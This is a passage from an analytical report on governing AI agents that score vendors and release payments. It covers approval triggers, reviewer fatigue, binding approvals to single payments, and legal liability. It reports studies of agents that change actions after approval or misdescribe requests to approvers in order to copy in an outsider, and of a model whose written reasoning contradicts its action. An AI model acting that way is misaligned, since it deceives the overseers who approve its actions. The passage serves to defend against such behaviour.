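Many of these controls appear in guidance for companies that deploy agents. In December 2025 OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents after consulting more than 100 experts. The eighth, cascading failures and known as ASI08, includes false signals that spread through automated pipelines. OWASP gives ten guidelines for preventing such failures, and the developer Velida, in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, tries to apply them to a health-data assistant. Six of them translate to the invented firm as follows:

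| OWASP guideline | Use at the invented firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce policy outside the agent | Payment gate | Tested in APort Vault and by Zhu and colleagues |
| Give one-time access and check each important action | Single-use payment authorisation | Zheng and colleagues ran a small local test of one-use payment rights |
| Isolate agents and limit their permissions | Separate scoring, vendor-record and payment agents | Established accounting practice, but no test above |
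| Check outputs before passing them on | Compare evidence with its source at each handoff | Singh and Pawar tested this on financial reports |
| Limit rates and pause on anomalies | Automatic stop | No payment test above |
| Expect components to fail | Hold the payment if a check is unavailable | No payment test above |

The FINOS entry covers many of the same issues. It lists weaknesses such as poor isolation, weak authentication between agents, unprotected shared databases and limited monitoring, but doesn't test remedies for them. It also concentrates on compromised agents. Under OWASP's definition, which Velida quotes, a cascading failure starts with any "initial malfunction", so the definition also covers an uncompromised scoring agent that reads the wrong register entry.

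If a gate correctly enforces a $25,000 cap, the vendor can't collect more than that without review. A firm doesn't need an experiment to show this, but it would need a trial on its own invoices to find out how many legitimate payments the cap delays.

General advice on reliability can also be wrong for payments. Velida's assistant stores earlier results, including older health records for up to an hour, so that it can still answer when a data source fails. A payment agent that did the same with vendor scores could pay the inspection company based on its old score of 86 while the system that had withdrawn that score was offline.

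## When should a person approve, and does it help?

When a payment gate holds an invoice, a person has to decide whether to release it. This review helps only if the right invoices reach that person and the person notices something the agents missed.

### Which invoices should go to a person?

Six triggers for human review are common. The last column applies each one to the $18,000 invoice from the rack-inspection company, which has a score of 86:

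| Trigger | What it is good at finding | Would it stop this invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above $18,500 | Large losses | No, the invoice is for $18,000 |
| Score below 80 | Vendors the scoring agent already suspects | No |
| Uncertainty | Thin evidence and wavering scores | Yes, if the note about the bank account reaches the payment agent |
| Disagreement between agents | Mistakes that only one agent makes | Only if a second agent uses different evidence |
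| First payment to a new vendor | Sham companies, before they can bill again | Yes |
| Changed bank details | Hijacked vendor accounts | No, the account has not changed |

If only low scores trigger human review, a score that is wrongly high will be missed. At the invented firm, the clerks could catch all 18 fraudulent vendors below the cut-off and still miss the two above it. If 60% of fraudsters fooled the scoring agent, the clerks would review 57 vendors a year instead of 67, while losses would rise from $37,000 to $222,000. Raising the cut-off to 90 would send more honest vendors to review but still pass a fraudster whose forged accounts earn a 95.

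Uncertainty is a better trigger for human review, but it misses confident mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a model that labels what an agent's tools can do, so that software can block the kinds of action a user has forbidden. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was confident about most of its mistakes, so those were never sent to a person.

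A gate can check a payment's amount, whether it is a first payment and whether the bank account has changed, all without trusting the scoring agent. Software companies recommend similar triggers for human approval. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* (2026), Tungsten's Emily Nash-Walker recommends automating routine supplier payments and keeping people for large amounts, unusual countries and other exceptions. Bellucco-Chatham, in *Can you trust AI agents?*, recommends human approval for payments above a threshold. Tungsten and Zip, Bellucco-Chatham's employer, both sell software for automating this work, so they gain when customers automate the remaining payments.

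### Do people correct automated advice?

In the most recent large test, users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

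Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. Even so, a catch rate this low should concern any firm that counts a click on "approve" as a check.

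People did better in Yan's main experiment but still allowed many actions they hadn't requested. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to decide on every action and approved 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote rules saying which kinds of action the assistant could take without asking, had to ask about, or could never take. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. One of the seven was buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which 32% of the first group and 61% of the second approved. Some participants may have wanted the pass, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

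*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied the task closest to accounts payable. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules to spot. A clerk at the invented firm may likewise notice a wrong total but miss a charge that the contract doesn't allow.

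The effort of rejecting a figure also mattered. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, including fewer needless ones. If the firm's clerks must write a reason for rejecting an invoice but not for approving it, they have a similar incentive to approve. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

Online workers may be a poor guide to how professionals behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a real failure that supports this. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County used a risk score from 1 to 20, where higher meant riskier, to help decide which calls to investigate.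 A software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose risk it understated and about 30% of the others.

The staff could look up the underlying records and had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, though they couldn't test this. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

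In lending, people have improved on automated recommendations, but only under some conditions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loans approved in 2024 by a Chinese lender. An AI recommended the terms, and a loan officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decided. On average, the officers' changes raised profit. The officers added more profit when they used information the AI lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, and less at peak hours or when they came from the same town as the borrower.

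*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan decisions. Lu said in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a few well-chosen overrides, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main improvement was that lenders rejected fewer good borrowers. For the invented firm, this suggests that clerks can identify honest vendors who score below 80. It is weaker evidence that they can spot a fraudulent vendor who scores 86.

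### Should the reviewer see the score first?

A clerk who sees the score of 86 first tends to lean towards it and may overlook evidence against it. The alternative is to show the clerk the evidence first. For the rack-inspection company, the clerk would check the register entry, the bank's record of the account holder and the six inspection reports, and write down a decision before seeing the score. A second person would then review any case where the score conflicted with the clerk's decision.

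Some research supports this order. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining separate human and AI judgments was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Its data included people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine.

However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the benefit may not carry over to accountants. Compulsory checks take time and can become a formality, and people who commit to an answer early may defend it even when it is wrong. People can also trust an AI too little. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that the doctors gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They concluded that it was usually best to give a case to either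 a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

The clerk's decision also depends on what appears alongside the score. In the loan experiment, evaluators who could see which factors had driven a recommendation were better at choosing when to override it, because they could notice when those factors didn't fit the case. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), by contrast, an agent's coherent written justification created misplaced confidence. The invented firm should therefore show the clerk facts to check, such as "account holder not confirmed", and leave out any paragraph arguing that the vendor is safe.

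### What happens when the queue grows

Suppose the firm pays 10,000 invoices a month, mostly to established vendors, and a quick review takes six minutes:

| Share sent to review | Reviews a month | Hours a month | Reviews per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 25 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 300 | 150 |

At 30%, the work would occupy two full-time clerks, each making 75 decisions a day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Clerks may not tire at the same rate, but each of these two would make more than 50 decisions every day, whereas a single clerk with 25 decisions a day would not reach that number.

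Clerks can therefore catch less fraud when the queue is longer. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, with six of them in the 5% queue and nine in the 30% queue. The clerks catch more fraud in the longer queue only if they keep more than two thirds of their original catch rate. If they catch half the frauds in the short queue, they find three a month. If their catch rate then falls as much as it did in Anthropic's test, they find one or two a month in the longer queue, while reviewing six times as many invoices.

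*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulates the same trade-off with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with every request. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the agent never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The researchers chose how quickly the approver tires, and the ranking of the three policies changes with that rate.

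Sending people fewer cases doesn't guarantee careful review. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, and people who saw only ten blocked 54%. But too many requests can lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked 80 of 290 incident reports to automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. A clerk could likewise skip review by approving a day's whole list at once.

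### Finding what the triggers miss

Reviewing the 500 escalated invoices shows how many were false alarms, but not how many of the 9,500 invoices paid automatically should have been escalated. The firm can estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the 9,500, because any of them can be selected whatever its score.

Random checks work best on common errors. Suppose 3% of automatic payments rely on a score from the wrong register entry, like the rack-inspection company's. A random sample of 100 payments has a 95% chance of including at least one of these, and takes ten hours to review at six minutes each. The reviewer has to go back to the register, because the vendor record will show the check as successful.

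Fraud is much harder to find by sampling. Even after a year of clean monthly samples, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 24 fraudulent payments a month. The firm will learn more by recording every mistake in the evidence than by waiting for a proven fraud. It can also sample large payments more heavily, if it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate.

Bellucco-Chatham mentions a company that checked 5% of its invoice classifications and accepted an unknown error rate in the other 95%. If the company chose the 5% at random, it could have estimated that rate. For instance, 10 errors in 500 checks would suggest an error rate of 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%.

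The firm should test its reviewers too. Anthropic's method of swapping in one dangerous request would work with invoices. A manager could add a few fake invoices to the clerks' queue each month, set the gate to block payment on them, and count how many the clerks reject.

### Tying the approval to one payment

Even when a careful clerk approves each payment, a wrong one can go through if the screen is misleading or someone changes the payment after approval. Kodathala and colleagues start from a European rule for remote electronic payments, which ties the customer's approval code to one payee and one amount. The customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

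They built a system that applies the same idea to agents. At the invented firm it would work like this:

1. The payment agent asks to pay an invoice. A gateway on a separate computer, which the agent can't control, records the exact payee, amount and bank account and computes a fingerprint of the record.
2. The gateway creates the approval screen from that record and shows it on the clerk's phone.
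3. If the clerk approves, the phone signs the fingerprint with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway makes the payment it recorded in the first step, once only, and refuses if the agent sends different details.

This resembles the single-use authorisation that Blackburn and colleagues propose, but adds a person's signature. Many current tools lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms in software for building agents. In four, someone could change the action after a person had approved it.

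The signature proves which payment the clerk's phone approved, but the clerk knows only what the screen showed. In one test, 15 language models acted as approvers for an agent that tried to send a report to the right person and secretly copy in an outsider. All 15 approved the action when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw a screen built from the actual request. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% using the agent's description and 98% using the screen built from the request.

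The trusted screen also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholders, the figure would have been about 2%. The researchers tested no people, so how much the screen would help clerks is unknown. A simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote did better with the trusted screen only after the researchers removed the agent's explanation from it.

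A payee's name can also mislead the person approving a payment. The sample approval screen for Google's AP2 shows a name the merchant chooses, while the software checks the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. The invented firm's screen should show the account number and the name the bank has on file. This protects against a substituted account, but not against a sham vendor with an account in its own name.

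### More people or more automation?

The best argument for having a person approve every large payment is that a person can find out things that aren't in the file, for instance by calling one of the six sites. Large payments are also rare enough to investigate properly. If the firm spent half an hour on each of its 100 largest payments a month, as the loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study did with applicants, the work would take 50 hours, the same as 500 six-minute reviews.

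The hotline and lending studies support this argument because they measured what experienced people added to an automated recommendation. *Machine + Man* (2019) also supports it. Costello, Down and Mehta studied businesses deciding how much credit to give their customers, and gave a random half of them a slider for adjusting a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, those with more discretion reduced their credit risk more on average. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with AI help also caught most of the AI's mistakes.

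The evidence for automating more decisions comes from tests in which machines outperformed people. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the machine's advantage came from the harder cases that firms usually send to people. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none.

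Better automation can also make human review worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters tended to put in less effort when the algorithm's advice was very good. Similarly, a clerk who has seen hundreds of correct scores may stop checking new ones.

Comparing machines with people working alone doesn't settle whether a person should check a machine's decision. Quick approvals seem to add little. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. A six-minute look at a vendor with a score of 86 may add just as little, but the test doesn't show what a half-hour investigation would find.

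Lending models also draw on large numbers of unpaid loans, while the invented firm's scoring agent has few failures to learn from, since the firm confirms only about two frauds a year among vendors that passed. The evidence for automation is therefore most relevant to tasks with plenty of feedback, such as spotting duplicate invoices, and least relevant to assessing unfamiliar vendors.

The firm would do best to automate small repeat invoices and reserve its clerks' time for large payments, first payments and changes of bank account. Spending half an hour on each of its roughly 83 new vendors a month would add about 42 hours to the 50 spent on the largest payments. The total, about 92 hours, is less than a third of the time needed to glance at 30% of all invoices.

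## Who answers for a decision based on someone else's score?

Credit ratings are the best-documented case of firms acting automatically on a score that somebody else produced. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors, banks and regulators wrote these ratings into many of their rules. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issued nearly all ratings.

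### What a credit rating could trigger

An investment mandate sets out what a fund manager may buy. Many mandates allowed only "investment grade" bonds, those rated BBB− or better on S&P's scale. If S&P lowered a bond by one step, from BBB− to BB+, managers with such a mandate could no longer buy it and often had to sell, even if they thought S&P was wrong. The invented firm's cut-off has a similar effect when a vendor's score drops from 80 to 79.

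Collateral contracts used ratings too. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments, and many of its contracts required it to hand over more cash as security if its own rating fell. It was already handing over billions because the investments had lost value. On 15 September 2008 all three agencies downgraded AIG. The company estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice, for extra collateral and for contracts that the downgrade allowed its customers to end. It didn't have the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Because of the contracts, the agencies' lower opinion of AIG's ability to pay became one of the reasons it couldn't pay.

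Ratings that were too high also did great damage. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. To rate a bundle of mortgage bonds, the agencies relied heavily on the bonds' existing ratings and didn't examine the underlying home loans. A payment agent that reads only a vendor's score depends on earlier work in the same way.

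S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over those ratings by the US Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. In 2012, an Australian court held S&P liable to local councils that had lost most of the money they had invested in AAA-rated notes, although the councils had no contract with S&P. An appeal court upheld this in 2014. The bank that designed the notes and the firm that sold them to the councils were also liable.

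### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to remove from their regulations any requirement to rely on credit ratings and to substitute other standards of creditworthiness. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not finish removing ratings from its rule for money market funds until 2015. The Act left private parties free to keep ratings in their own mandates and contracts.

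The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles in 2010 that also covered private firms. It wanted banks and investors to make their own credit assessments and treat ratings as one input. It also said that rating changes shouldn't automatically trigger large, sudden collateral calls under margin agreements. When the Board reviewed progress in 2014, regulators had removed many references to ratings from their rules, but firms were slower to develop their own ways of assessing credit, which requires skill and data.

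The invented firm has the same difficulty, since two known frauds a year are too few for it to make a precise assessment of its own. It can still follow the Board's advice about sudden triggers by lowering a vendor's approval limit in steps as the score falls, so that a one-point drop doesn't stop automatic payment altogether.

AIG's case differs from vendor scoring in several ways. AIG's collapse threatened the financial system because thousands of institutions dealt with it and the downgrade was public. The invented firm's score of 86 is private, and a mistake can cost only that firm money, up to the amount of its exposure. Borrowers paid for most credit ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to please them, whereas the invented firm pays for its own scoring. The AIG trigger took effect when a rating fell, but the firm loses money mainly when a score stays too high.

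The comparison becomes closer if many buyers use the same commercial score. Suppose 40 customers each owe a supplier $18,000, and a data error lowers the supplier's shared score from 81 to 79. If all 40 hold their payments for review, $720,000 is delayed. The supplier might then miss payments on its own bills, and the error would have helped cause the financial trouble that the lower score wrongly indicated.

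### When producing a score counts as making a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing, such as scoring, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

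A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had reached her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it calculated the probability that a person would repay, but that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21).

The EU Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the bureau wouldn't have to explain a decision the lender had formally made, and the lender couldn't explain how the bureau had calculated the score.

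The ruling doesn't define how much reliance is "strong", but a firm can measure its own by counting how often its clerks depart from the score. At the invented firm, 49 honest vendors and 18 fraudulent ones score below the cut-off. If clerks review all 67 and approve the 49 honest ones, they depart from the low score in 73% of cases. If they reject nearly everyone with a low score, their review changes little and the score is effectively the decision.

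In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a formula or a long technical account of every step is not. A company that wants to keep details secret must show them to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the person's rights against the company's.

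For a vendor with a score of 72, such an explanation might be "if the bank had confirmed the account holder, the score would have been 84". If the score comes from a points table, the firm can calculate the new score directly. If it comes from a language model, the firm should rerun the assessment several times with that one fact changed, because the model's prediction of the new score may be wrong.

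Both rulings apply to individuals, so they don't cover most vendors that are companies. A self-employed safety inspector who trades under her own name may be covered. If the firm refused to work with her because of an automated score, the refusal could significantly affect her livelihood. It is less clear that a two-day delay for review would affect her significantly enough. The GDPR also protects a named director's data in a company's file. But if the firm turns the company down, Article 22 protects the director only if the decision significantly affects the director personally.

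### What a paying company has to control

Accounting law applies more broadly than privacy law because it concerns the firm's own money. Companies listed in the United States must keep reasonably detailed and accurate books, and controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger listed companies an outside auditor checks those controls.

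At the invented firm, management authorises automatic payments by setting the cut-off at 80 and the limit at $18,500, so the $18,000 payment for fake inspections follows the rules. An auditor would ask whether the rules were reasonable, whether anyone tested them, and who can change the score or the limit.

The SEC investigated nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to fraudsters posing by email as executives or vendors. One company paid eight invoices totalling $1.5 million after receiving fake bank details for a vendor, and learned of the fraud when the real vendor complained about late payment. The SEC decided not to bring charges, but its 2018 report warned companies to review their payment controls with such frauds in mind. The employees who misread these emails weren't using AI, but a company that uses a payment agent still has a duty to have controls that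 catch such fraud.

The seriousness of a control weakness depends on the errors it could allow, not just the amount already lost. Management must report a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time. One $18,000 payment is unlikely to matter much to a large company's accounts, but if the same bug could raise every vendor's score, the possible error is far larger than that payment.

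If the firm buys its scores, it can ask the supplier for a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor describes and tests a service company's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. The report might show that only authorised staff can change the scoring software, but not how many fraudulent vendors score above 80, which the firm still has to measure itself. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require a private company to assess these controls, though its lenders may ask about them.

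### What bank supervisors now expect

Banks have long had separate guidance on models, much of it from a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

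Several principles in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* apply well to a scoring pipeline. Banks should consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions. An accurate model can still be risky if a bank misuses it, and using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis. A bank should also check that a model it buys is accurate and suits its purpose, even if the seller keeps the code secret. These principles would apply if a bank started using a financial-health rating to approve payments.

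However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that only applies fixed rules not based on statistical or financial theory. Suppose a bank uses a conventional fraud classifier to score vendors, a language model to decide whether to request payment, and a payment gate to check the limits. Only the classifier is clearly within scope. Under the footnote, banks should use their wider risk management for everything else. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The agencies acknowledged that more work was needed. In the bulletin it issued with the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI agents (OCC, 2026).

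The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply unusually capable systems. The OCC tells examiners to look more at what an AI system is allowed to do and what happens if it fails than at how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a payment agent deserves close attention even if it only compares 86 with 80.

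Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors an examiner might consider, including whether an action can be reversed and how the system depends on others. It also notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published a similar document in September, with questions, document requests and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many banks below the $30 billion mark may face questions about AI from them.

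None of this applies directly to the invented firm, because it isn't a bank, but the firm could still use the OCC's test to decide which of its agents to examine first.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it calls high-risk. According to DLA Piper (2026), the high-risk credit category covers systems meant to judge the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings) or give them credit scores, so it doesn't include scores for limited companies. The Act also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper from IBM Promontory, describes many AI systems for financial decisions as high-risk, but the credit category is narrower than this suggests.

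A self-employed vendor could again be treated differently. If the firm scores her finances to predict whether she can pay her debts, the system may be high-risk. If it only checks whether her bank account and tax number are genuine, the fraud exception probably applies. A single trust score that mixes both kinds of evidence is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to help firms decide. A firm with many sole traders among its vendors should record what each score is used for.

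The firm has time to do this. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for this group of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. So as of December 2026, the high-risk duties don't yet apply even to a score in the credit category. From December 2027, a firm using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

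Reusing a score can also shift the heavier duties to the firm that reuses it. Under the Act, a firm takes on a provider's duties if it gives an AI system a new purpose that makes the system high-risk. If the invented firm bought a tool for checking companies' tax numbers and began using it to judge whether sole traders were creditworthy, it could no longer leave compliance mainly to the seller.

### Who can correct a wrong score?

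Legal responsibility is of little practical use to a firm that can't get a mistake fixed. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least common governance that the agents share. Their tiers describe agents that interact, but they also work for the scores that agents exchange:

| Where the score comes from | Tier | Who can correct it | What the invented firm can do alone |
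|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own scoring agent | Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent | The firm | Withdraw the score, hold payments and repair the agent |
| A partner in a shared system | Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | The partner, or whoever the rules appoint | Stop using the score and ask for a correction |
| Strangers on a public register | Open environment: no central authority | Possibly nobody | Ignore the score or give it less weight |

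Suppose the rack-inspection company's score of 86 came from the invented firm's own agent. When the auditor finds in August that the agent read the wrong register entry, the firm can withdraw the score that day.

Now suppose the firm belongs to a buying group whose 30 members share vendor scores, and another member produced the 86. The firm can hold its own payments, but the other 29 may keep paying. If each caps automatic payments to a new vendor at $25,000, they could lose up to $725,000 in total. The member that made the mistake may also be slow to admit it if doing so could lead to claims. The group therefore needs rules on who can suspend a score while the members investigate, and how quickly the others must hear about it.

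On an open network, the firm may have no contract with the person who wrote the rating. In ERC-8004, the blockchain register where Xiong and colleagues found so many linked reviewers, a reviewer can withdraw their own feedback and others can reply to it, but no authority can delete a false rating. A payment agent can safely use such ratings as a reason to check a vendor more closely, but they are a poor reason to release money.

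A firm can also have less control over its own agent than it thinks. If the scoring agent runs on a rented model, the supplier may change the model without notice. IBM Promontory warns that this can shift an agent's behaviour without leaving a clear audit trail. It recommends contract terms on updates, followed by compatibility tests and monitoring. At the invented firm, the updated agent should rescore some vendors with known outcomes before any new score can release a payment.

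### What a contract can and can't assign

A firm can't avoid responsibility for a decision by blaming the AI agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The companies can still dispute who caused the loss and how much each should pay.

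A contract with the scoring supplier can settle some of this in advance, but the usual terms favour the supplier. According to Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, standard AI contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude consequential damages, meaning indirect losses. Suppose the invented firm pays $12,000 a year for scores, and a faulty update lets 12 fraudulent vendors through for $222,000. Under that cap, the firm could recover at most about 5% of its loss. The supplier might also argue that money paid to a fraudster is an indirect loss, and if that argument succeeded, the firm would recover nothing.

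The causes of a failure are also hard to separate. Foley & Lardner point out that the fault may lie in the model, the data, the configuration or the lack of oversight, and may involve several companies at once. In the rack-inspection case, the supplier's agent might have read the wrong register entry. But the supplier would point out that the invented firm also ignored a note about the bank account, and that the manager who ordered the inspections confirmed them without calling a site.

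A supplier that promised to repay every loss would have to charge at least $37,000 a year, because that is how much the firm loses in a normal year to fraudulent vendors that pass. Reviewing all the invoices would cost only $320 more than buying the promise at that price, so the firm would gain almost nothing from the promise.

A narrower promise makes more sense. The supplier could agree to repay losses when it reports a check it never did, or did on the wrong company. It would pay for the wrong register entry but not for a skilful forgery. This gives the supplier a reason to improve the work it controls, while the firm keeps the risk it accepted when it chose the cut-off. The firm should also negotiate a cap that reflects its exposure, since under a $12,000 cap it could recover no more than that, however good the promise.

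Foley & Lardner also recommend writing the agent's spending limits into the contract, stating who must validate the data, and requiring the supplier to provide decision logs and cooperate with audits. A contract for bought scores should also require the supplier to report withdrawn scores promptly.

Some duties stay with the firm regardless of the contract. It must keep accurate books, and US authorities can penalise it for paying a sanctioned company even if it didn't know the company was sanctioned. A supplier can agree to reimburse some of the resulting costs, but regulators will still pursue the firm. The bank is unlikely to refund a payment that the firm's own software properly authorised.

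IBM Promontory recommends that a firm name an owner for each agent, responsible for its design, permissions and performance. This can leave no one responsible for the payment agent's use of the scoring agent's score. The scoring agent's owner can say the score was only for onboarding, and the payment agent's owner can say the score was wrong. The invented firm should therefore also name someone who answers for the decision to allow an $18,000 payment based on a score of 86.

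### Records that show why the firm paid

Suppose the firm pays the inspection company in April and a dispute begins two years later. By then the scoring agent may run on another model, the cut-off may have changed and the manager may have left. The firm would need these records from the day of payment:

| What the firm has to show | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Which score the agent used | The score's identifier, value, date and permitted use |
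| Where the score came from | The versions of the model and its instructions, and copies of the evidence it read |
| Why the rules allowed payment | The cut-off and limit in force, who set them and the figures behind them |
| What the payment gate checked | Each check and its result, with the account number and amount |
| Whether the service arrived | The six reports and the name of the person who confirmed them |
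| Whether a person approved | The approver's name and a copy of the screen they saw, or a note that nobody reviewed it |

Copies matter because a web page or register entry can change after the agent reads it. The handoff record covers much of the first two rows, but the rest comes from other systems, so each entry needs the same payment identifier.

The firm can prove the gate's decision by running the same fixed rules on the saved values. It can't reliably reproduce a language model's score by rerunning the model, which may return a different score for the same documents, so it has to save the model's original output.

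IBM Promontory wants auditors to learn to examine an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That text may help an investigator find a mistake, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. As Kwon found, a model can write that the evidence for a request is weak and still grant it. The saved inputs, the rule and the payment instruction are better evidence because the firm can check them against other records.

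The GDPR limits how long a firm may keep personal data without a good reason, including data on sole traders and named directors. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but the median workplace fraud lasts 12 months, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before it discovered the fraud. The invented firm should keep its records for as long as tax authorities, auditors and courts may still ask about a payment, and delete personal details that no longer help to explain it.
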